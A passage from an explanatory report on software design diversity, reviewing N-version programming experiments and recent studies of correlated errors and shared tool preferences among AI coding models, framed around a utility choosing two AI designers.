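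| Count over 100 changes | Pair 1: unrelated errors, same slant | Pair 2: shared errors, opposite slants |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in which each designer errs | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Changes in which both err | 1 | 8 |
| Both err, if errors were independent | 1 | 1 |
| Changes in which each designer picks company A | 70 and 70 | 70 and 30 |
| Changes in which both pick company A | 49 | 21 |
| Both pick company A, if choices were independent | 49 | 21 |

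Comparing the work of Pair 1 would expose nine of each designer's ten errors but do little about the slant. If the engineers tossed a coin whenever the two designers disagreed, company A would get the 49 changes that both designers gave it and half of the 42 on which they disagreed, for a total of 70, the same as with one designer. Comparing Pair 2's work would miss most errors, but company A would get only 50 changes, 21 by agreement and 29 by coin toss. A utility choosing between these pairs would have to decide whether it was more worried about errors or slant.

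A majority vote would make a shared slant worse. Three designers who each independently pick company A 70% of the time would give it a majority in 78% of decisions, and five would in 84%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for errors. If more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes it more likely to be wrong on that input. This is probably rare for errors, but a slant towards one of two options means picking it more than half the time, if an even split is the fair comparison.

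Covariance alone is therefore the wrong measure of a shared slant. A better one starts from a baseline b(x), the probability that an even-handed designer would take option c at decision x. Each designer's departure from it is d(x) = s(x) − b(x), and the average product of two designers' departures shows whether they lean the same way:

E[d₁ d₂] = E[d₁] E[d₂] + Cov(d₁, d₂)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, but here the product of the averages matters as much as the covariance. A clearly positive result means the designers share a slant, a result near zero means their slants are unrelated, and a negative result means they lean in opposite directions. The covariance is zero for both pairs, but with a baseline of 0.5, Pair 1 scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and Pair 2 scores 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04.

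Measures that make designers' errors differ may not make their slants differ. Almeida and colleagues found that having models write in different programming languages reduced the overlap between their failures, but a designer could switch from Java to C++ and still send every message through company A. Changing the prompt may not help much either. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the choice of model affected stated preferences about flights, restaurants and products more than the wording of the prompt did. The nine models they tested also disagreed substantially, even about the most popular options, which is a reason not to assume that all models share a slant. However, preferences about restaurants may not predict preferences about databases well.

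### Where the extension is weaker

An input such as a sensor reading comes from outside the program, so both versions receive the same one. But a designer partly determines which decisions it has to make. If one builds a system that needs a message service and the other finds a way to do without, they have no shared decision to compare. A designer may also write its own list of options. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found strong, repeatable preferences among answers with no clear winner, and unexpected interactions when models both wrote the list of alternatives and ranked it. To compare two designers fairly, the utility's engineers would have to give both the same decisions and the same options.

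Decisions also depend on earlier ones. The formula still holds for a single decision if each designer works on its own copy of the project. But if the second designer takes over the first one's half-finished system, the first designer's choices can shape the second's even if the two never communicate, as in Catal and colleagues' test with a ready-made first file.

The largest difficulty is choosing a baseline. A program that lets the tank overflow is wrong whatever other programs do, but a designer that picks company A 70% of the time is slanted only relative to some baseline. An even split is a fair baseline only if the options are equally good. If they aren't, the formula can count shared good judgement as a shared slant.

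Parikh's results show that whether a model looks slanted depends on what it is compared with. Asked for a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time, so a model that gives this answer is typical of language models. But the same model has a strong slant compared with word frequency in written text, where "potato" is more common than "carrot", because "potato" accounted for only 4 of the 828 answers. Parikh also found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

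Other models, such as Catal and colleagues' three controls, are a reasonable baseline for checking whether one designer is unusual. A slant shared by all the models cancels out in that comparison, so detecting it requires an outside reference, such as what experienced engineers choose on the same jobs. Those engineers will have their own habits, though, and more and more of them now work with AI tools.

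The utility could also set the baseline itself by deciding that no company should supply more than half of its services. It then wouldn't need to know what an unbiased designer would do. But it would be measuring how far the system is from what the utility wants, and a designer might exceed the limit for good reasons.

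## What experiments with independently written programs found

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the more difficulty varies between inputs, the further separately written programs are from failing independently. To measure this effect on a real problem, researchers needed many people to write programs for the same job.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification.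 The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project, and sent their questions by email. They could use any reference books, as competing companies could.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different 200 for each program so that the test wouldn't filter the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program. A program produced 241 true-or-false results for each input, and it failed on that input if any of them was wrong. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so the researchers estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

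Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. The total number of shared failures was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number (z = 100.51), while a z-score of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

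Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the faults that programs had in common in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the 1,000,000 inputs, and a Californian program that failed on 936 inputs failed on all 323 of those. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input (the expected number of shared failures is 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3).

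### How programs come to fail together

One shared mistake was in checking whether three radar points lay on a straight line, which the programs had to do. A program can check this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and measuring that angle. The points are on a line if the angle is 180 degrees, with the corner between the other two points, or zero, with the corner at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

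Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Different mistakes can also cause shared failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and that some were in completely different parts of the programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains one way this can happen. Suppose the utility's alarm sounds if any of ten conditions is true. If one condition really is true, the alarm sounds even if the program has calculated the other nine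 wrongly. An error that makes a false condition come out true therefore shows up only when all the other conditions are false. Two programs with unrelated errors of this kind will tend to fail on the same inputs.

The missile problem contains many such "or" rules. Bishop's analysis suggests that they could make joint failures ten to a hundred times more common than if the programs failed independently, so the problem may be close to a worst case for this effect. The effect can't be the only cause of joint failures, because a later NASA experiment found them in a problem with little room for hidden errors.

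Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, which fits the very similar answers the students gave when asked what had given them the most trouble. Another possible explanation is that ordinary testing catches one-off mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. Bishop describes a reactor-protection experiment whose results are consistent with this. Specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found in that experiment, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

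### The dispute over the result

The sharpest critics were Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless imitation of the method. Avizienis described the experiment as using a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance.

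Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than those in the critics' experiments. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while programs in an earlier experiment by Kelly failed on 27%, although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. The critics, like Knight and Leveson, had used students. Experience didn't obviously help, since one participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming had failures that correlated with those of a student who had none.

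Joseph also objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said the students had already tested their own programs and the 200 cases only screened those programs for the experiment. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

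The critics said their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given a different result. Six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults, whereas independence concerns failures, and that nobody had published a test of independence for those programs.

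The critics also pointed out that UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and Knight and Leveson's to only six, and they thought the shorter one gave the missile programs less room to differ. Knight and Leveson thought the longer one was more restrictive, because much of it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so UCLA's designs were nearly identical from the start. Similarly, if the utility gives its two AI designers a more detailed specification, it removes ambiguities that could mislead both but also leaves them fewer ways to differ.

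Knight and Leveson were right that independently written programs don't fail independently. A NASA-led group that included Kelly analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption of independence. The critics had a better case that a careful process reduces shared failures. According to Bishop, a majority vote among three programs in the NASA experiment reduced failures by a factor of only about four compared with a single program. In a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, which used a stricter process, the factor was about 13, or 58 if the voting system could also correct a failed program. Bishop attributes the improvement to better programs with fewer common faults. But the two experiments used different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the process.

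### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Knight and Leveson's programs also provide evidence for using several versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems in which two out of three programs had to agree were, on average, roughly ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of these systems were still considerably worse than some single programs, which is unsurprising because six of the programs never failed. If the utility could tell in advance which programs would never fail, it would need only one of them.

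More exactly, the average improvement was 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600-fold. One bad program accounted for about half of all the failures, so part of the improvement came from outvoting it.

Whether this improvement justifies the cost depends on what else the money could buy, such as one excellent program instead of three ordinary ones. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that several versions are more reliable and more cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. He argued that voting reduces failures by a larger factor than improving a program from ordinary to excellent, even though the versions sometimes fail together. He also assumed that voting brings a larger improvement as the individual programs get better.

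In *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked that last assumption against two data sets. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time and recalculating the averages. For the NASA programs, they compared six operating conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. The table gives some of their results as average failures per million inputs.

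| Programs | Single program | Two-out-of-three system | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| Without the worst one | 354 | 32 | 11 times |
| Without the worst four | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Without the worst nine | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| NASA, condition with fewest failures | 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |
| NASA, another mild condition | 73 | 17 | 4.3 times |
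| NASA, a harder condition | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| NASA, hardest condition | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

The missile programs roughly follow Hatton's pattern, although the improvement from voting falls before it rises. The NASA programs mostly show the reverse, with voting helping least where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the improvement can rise or fall as single programs become more reliable, and that the direction is very hard to predict for a particular project, so nobody can assume that several versions are always better value for money.

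Others have favored a single good version. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha considered how to spend a limited budget of time and money, and concluded that one reliable program is almost always a better choice than taking a vote among three, according to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). AI designers could change this calculation, because a second version may now cost very little to write. The utility would still have to pay to run both versions and investigate their disagreements.

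### Millions of small programs

These arguments rest on a few dozen programs. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) draws on a collection of more than 2.5 million from the Online Judge, a website where people around the world submit solutions to programming problems for automatic marking. The collection covered about 1,500 problems, and most of the programmers were probably university students.

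For each problem analysed, van der Meulen calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would both fail on the same input, then removed the least reliable programs from the pool to see how the result changed as quality improved. Unreliable programs failed almost independently of each other. Among reliable programs, a pair failed together about 100 times less often, on average, than a single program failed.

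The improvement is large, but the more reliable the programs are, the further it falls short of what independent failures would give. If two programs each failed on one input in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail together 10,000 times less often than either one does. Van der Meulen attributes the shortfall to stronger correlation among the faults left in reliable programs. For one problem, 8,069 incorrect first attempts failed in 1,012 different patterns, only a few of which were common.

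Using different programming languages helped only a little. The only significant difference van der Meulen found in the types of fault was that C and C++ programmers made many mistakes in simple counting loops, while Pascal programmers made almost none.

The figure of 100 is not directly comparable with the 19 for three missile programs, because a pair can reveal an error when its outputs differ but can't show which output is right. This is useful if the utility has a safe response to a disagreement, such as stopping the pump. If the pump has to keep running, the utility needs a third version or another way to decide. The Online Judge programs were also very small, and their programmers could resubmit after the website marked an answer wrong, so control software may not improve by the same amount.

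### Why testing can't establish independence

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely rare, which engineers usually take to mean at most one per billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

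Independence appears to offer a way around this. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, which is common enough to measure. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about three in a trillion:

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If the programs failed independently, the voted system, run once per second, would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, the same measurements are consistent with any chance of failure from zero to about 1% per hour.

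Testing can't establish that the versions fail independently, either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur roughly once in several billion hours. If they actually occur once in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

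An experiment can therefore show that programs don't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it can't establish that they do at the levels of reliability where engineers most want to rely on independence. This matters less for more modest reliability targets, because engineers can test the complete system without assuming anything about how its versions fail. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 46,000 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Whether the utility could do the same would depend on how reliable its pump controls need to be.

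### What Airbus and Boeing did

Aircraft makers had to decide whether to use diverse software while these questions were still open. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. The later A320, A330 and A340 families also used diverse software for flight control. Bishop describes the arrangement as self-checking pairs, in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If the two disagree by too much, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over.

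Airbus did not depend on independence to get these aircraft certified. Littlewood and colleagues explain that diversity was only an additional reason for confidence. In 2001, they found no reports of software design faults causing a catastrophic failure in safety-critical systems of this kind. They call this weak evidence, because too little data is public to show whether the same effort spent another way would have worked as well.

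Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777, although it used different types of processor. Keeping software teams separate would have restricted their communication with the system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every version can follow them correctly and still do the wrong thing.

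The experiments give Boeing's concern some support. In one project that Bishop reviews, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a simple reactor-protection system. Every fault the researchers found by comparing the programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. The teams often interpreted the unclear passages differently, so comparison exposed some of these faults, but two faults each appeared in two of the programs.

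Separate teams can still ask questions through a coordinator, who sends any correction to everyone. This can take a lot of work. Teams in the NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the Iowa and Rockwell experiment. The utility would need a similar arrangement. If one AI designer asks what should happen when a sensor stops sending data, the utility's engineers should correct the specification for both designers. But if they also send both a suggested solution, they remove one way the designs might have differed.

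### Correct programs that choose differently

All these experiments measured errors against a fixed specification, not whether programmers shared a bias in the choices the specification left open. Knight and Leveson's programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines and, in the researchers' informal opinion, differed greatly in structure, algorithms and data structures. But the comparison covered only the 241 results, so it recorded none of these choices.

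Sometimes a free choice affects the output. In Bishop's example of a railway control system, two trains need the same stretch of track. Stopping either train is acceptable, but all the versions must agree on which one. If the system votes on each signal separately, it may combine parts of two valid plans into one that doesn't work. Engineers therefore make the versions vote on the whole decision before continuing. This keeps the trains safe, but if two of the three versions always favour the passenger train, the freight train will have to wait every time.

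## Whether different AI models err and choose alike

Knight and Leveson needed 27 students to get 27 programs. Coding agents can write that many far more cheaply, so researchers can now test whether programs from different AI models fail on the same inputs, as the students' programs did.

### The missile problem again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 missile specification to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models in total, and each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

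The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

That is 3.7 times the expected number. The excess among the students' programs was larger, roughly tenfold, but the ratio here is lowered by the worst program, which fails so often that its chance overlaps with other programs account for about three quarters of the expected 115. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and at least 419 shared failures would remain.

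Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Overlap can be scored only for pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Among the 158 such pairs from different agents, 87 (55%) overlapped perfectly, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent. Switching languages did no better than switching agents, with perfect overlap in 81 of 146 pairs (55%). However, 50 of the 158 cross-agent pairs showed no positive correlation, so a second agent sometimes failed on completely different inputs.

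The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ whenever the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

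Acceptance testing was unlikely to catch this, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Some Gemini programs also made a mistake much like the students' error with cosines. They measured an angle in a way that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore handled the one terrible program very well, but did almost nothing when two of the three programs shared the circle mistake.

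Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is decent evidence that voting protects against a bad program, but it comes from a single problem, with one program per combination of agent, model and language. The problem is forty years old, so the models may have seen solutions in training, which could have made their programs more alike.

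### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports a much broader study, in which twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but none of the largest models available at the time. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

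On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if the two programs failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 71.8% did.

Voting helped less because the programs' failures overlapped. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three 90% and a vote among five 91%. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among five would have been fully correct roughly 95% of the time. The table shows what share of the gain possible with independent failures each kind of group achieved.

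| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| With at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly mattered. There is a theoretical reason to expect little from repeated runs of one model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance during training from errors caused by gaps in the training data. Retraining on the same data can fix the chance errors but not those caused by gaps, and asking the same model again presumably can't fix those either.

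The choice of models mattered too. Votes that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least alike, captured 0.59 of the available gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weak models did worse with five programs than a single program did on average. The most reliable pair was correct 97% of the time, slightly less than GPT-OSS alone at 98%, so a utility that knew which designer was best would have done better to use only that one.

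Different failures can also come from the same misconception. For one problem about which cells of a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored its layout. Voting can still help when such programs fail on different tests, but other inputs might make them all fail at once.

Work on larger coding tasks also suggests that the model affects which tasks an agent solves more than the software around it does. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared agents on 500 tasks, counting a pair as agreeing on a task if both solved it or both failed it. Most pairs with different models in the same agent software agreed on 60–80% of tasks, while pairs with the same model in different software agreed on 85–93%. These figures include shared successes, so they overstate how alike the failures are. Two models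 that each solved 70% of the tasks would agree on 58% by chance if their results were unrelated.

### Pairing an AI program with a human one

Almeida and colleagues paired AI-written programs with human-written ones from the Online Judge website, all of which predate the widespread use of AI for coding. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed. For two of the three problems, the table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program. One problem is to find the longest run in a number sequence, and the other is to check whether one number divides the factorial of another.

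| Problem, and failure rate of a single program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factorial, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best on both problems because human and AI programs were prone to fail on different inputs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 sequence inputs, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%. (These rates include the less reliable programs, which the researchers removed to reach the low failure rates in the table.) Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, made AI programs differ more from each other on these two problems but did not change how well they complemented human ones.

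The exact multiples can be misleading. In one comparison, adding a program from a small open model to a human-written one appeared to cut failures by a factor of 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this deceptive because almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. They also warn that when very few faulty programs remain, a single type of fault can dominate the result.

Mixing programming languages helped to different degrees in the three coding studies. In the sequence problem, some pairs of AI programs in C++ and Java failed together even less often than independent programs would have. Mixing languages helped modestly across the 224 contest problems and barely helped on the missile problem. The benefit may depend on the kind of mistake, since using another language can prevent an error in handling memory but won't correct a wrong idea about circles.

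For the water utility, the results suggest that a human engineer could be a better second designer than another AI model, at least for catching errors. But the human programs are old and the problems are tiny. An engineer who now writes half their code with an AI assistant may be much less independent.

### Giving the same wrong answer

Two designers can fail on the same input in different ways. Comparing their outputs exposes the failure if the outputs differ, but not if both give the same wrong answer.

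Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models to measure how often two models make the same mistake. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

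Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, but models from different companies could also agree very closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Shared errors also distorted grading. A model marking the answers of weaker models was too generous, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The utility would face the same problem if it had one AI designer check another's work.

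Forecasting is a less convincing example. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between models, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise and contrasts their correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters.

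The measure tends to produce high correlations because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and choose their probabilities separately at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. That is higher than the correlation between any two of the models, even though the forecasters share no bias. Spiro also takes the human range from earlier research, so it may not be comparable with the models' results. The finding that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" is better evidence of a shared slant.

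### What to count as chance agreement

Exam results have a related problem: by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even unrelated models will agree more often than their overall accuracy suggests, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two such models each answer 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are hard. Each model is 60% accurate overall, which would suggest that they are both right or both wrong on 52% of questions (0.6² + 0.4²), but the true figure is 70%.

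Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a baseline that allows for difficulty. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) The baseline gives the probability that model j handles item i correctly as:

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the baseline can also allow for wrong answers that many models choose. Any correlation left after subtracting these predictions is unexplained similarity. Allowing for difficulty reduced the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

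This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the analysis has to infer difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated, because the analysis counted any question they all missed as hard. Adding other companies' models made the OpenAI models look alike again. The method is therefore least able to detect similarity when every model in the data is similar. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

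They can't tell from the Helm data whether its models are unusually alike. The Hugging Face data is clearer. Its models form two clusters that seem to reflect who developed them and how, rather than how accurate they are or which subjects they do best in. This suggests some real similarity.

To estimate how often both designers will fail together, the utility should count joint failures without adjusting for difficulty, since the tank overflows whatever the cause. It should adjust for difficulty when deciding whether to replace the second designer, because if an input is hard for every model, the replacement would probably fail on it too. The 65.9% figure for contest programs may also partly reflect difficulty, because its baseline treats all tests of one kind as equally hard. The circle mistake is firmer evidence of shared error, because the researchers found it in the code itself.

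### Do better models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for whether the same company made them. Their regression on the Helm data estimates that two models from different companies, when both are wrong, would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if their accuracy is average and about 74% if it is one standard deviation above average. Kim and colleagues report that another research group reached a similar conclusion with a different measure.

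By contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found that stronger models had more distinctive failures and that the most similar failures came from pairs of weak models. However, programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

Both findings could be right, because weak models fail differently on the two kinds of task. On an exam, a weak model may guess, which scatters its errors across the wrong options. A stronger model misses fewer questions, and those it misses are more likely to have a tempting wrong answer. In programming, weak models often make the same basic mistake. For one contest problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. The strongest models didn't make this mistake, so their remaining failures were less like those of other models.

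Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while the contest study counted failures on the same test, even if the wrong outputs differed. Question difficulty is a bigger concern for the exam result, because Jo and colleagues found that much of the correlation in the same data disappeared under their baseline. But the exam result covers hundreds of models, while the contest study had only a handful of strong ones.

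The contest study is the more relevant evidence for software, but it is too weak to support a general rule that better models fail more independently. Van der Meulen found the opposite in human-written programs, where failures were more strongly correlated among the more reliable programs. Better designers should still produce fewer joint failures, because each designer fails less often.

### Agreement in free choices

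There is much less evidence on whether models from different developers make the same free choices. The most direct comparison is in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, which asked eight models from six developers to start five kinds of Python project, 100 times each. The prompts didn't name any libraries (packages of ready-made code that programs use).

| Project | Main libraries the models used |
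|---|---|
| Database | SQLAlchemy in 99–100% of every model's programs |
| Collecting data from websites | Beautiful Soup and Requests in 100% of every model's programs |
| Web server | Flask in 98–100% for six models; Claude 3.5 Haiku used it in 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 39% |
| Deep learning | TensorFlow in 75–100% for six models; Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch and Mistral 7B always used Keras |
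| Distributed computing | Dask was the most common choice for five models; Qwen2.5-Coder always used Ray |

A second designer would have given the utility no new information about its options on the first two projects, but might have on the last two, depending on which models the utility chose. Across 525 smaller tasks, all eight models used the same three libraries most often, and none used more than 39 different libraries in total.

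Models may agree on a tool simply because it is a good choice. SQLAlchemy, for example, is well established, and many human programmers would choose it too. But the models seemed slower than people to adopt some newer tools. They used Flask in 88% of the web-server programs and its newer rival FastAPI in only 9%, although FastAPI had been gaining followers on GitHub much faster. They never used Polars, a fast-growing alternative to the data library pandas. GitHub followers are only a rough measure of quality or use, and the study had no human programmers doing the same tasks. The models are also old, and Claude Code's preferred tools have changed between versions, which suggests that the pattern could be quite different now.

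Models agree less when choosing between cloud companies, because several models in Catal and colleagues' experiments favoured their own makers' services. Even so, all three control models almost never chose IBM or Alibaba. Catal and colleagues also cite Gu and colleagues, who argue that models tend to use widely used libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job.

How models write code offers some indirect evidence. The study that used the 224 contest problems also scored how closely pairs of programs resembled each other in wording, structure and data flow. In C++, programs from the same model scored 0.76 on average and programs from different models 0.55. Much of the difference was in the wording, while the underlying structure varied less. However, these were short programs for well-defined puzzles, and similar code doesn't necessarily mean similar choices of supplier or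 design.

There seems to be almost no evidence on whether models make the same larger design decisions, such as how to divide a system into parts or where to keep its data. These decisions would be the hardest for the utility to reverse. The library study leaves architecture and data structures to future research. The utility's engineers can't find out what each model would choose simply by asking it. In the same study, models' top recommendation of a programming language for a project matched the language they used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

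## How many independent AI designers there are

Different AI models can make the same mistakes and pick the same tools, so the water utility can't judge its options just by counting them. Hundreds of products write code, but only a dozen or so companies train the models that most of these products run on, and those companies learn a lot from each other.

### The candidates in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clearest candidates for independent AI designers. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index of model ability in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with scores of up to 58, and Google came next with 50. Meta may be a fourth. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Meta's best model as fourth on Arena in the week of 16 November, behind three Google models. Arena ranks models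 by having people vote between their anonymous answers, so a high rank shows that people like a model's answers but doesn't show that its designs work.

The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Since January, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was outside Arena's top 20 but only 39 points behind the leader, so voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

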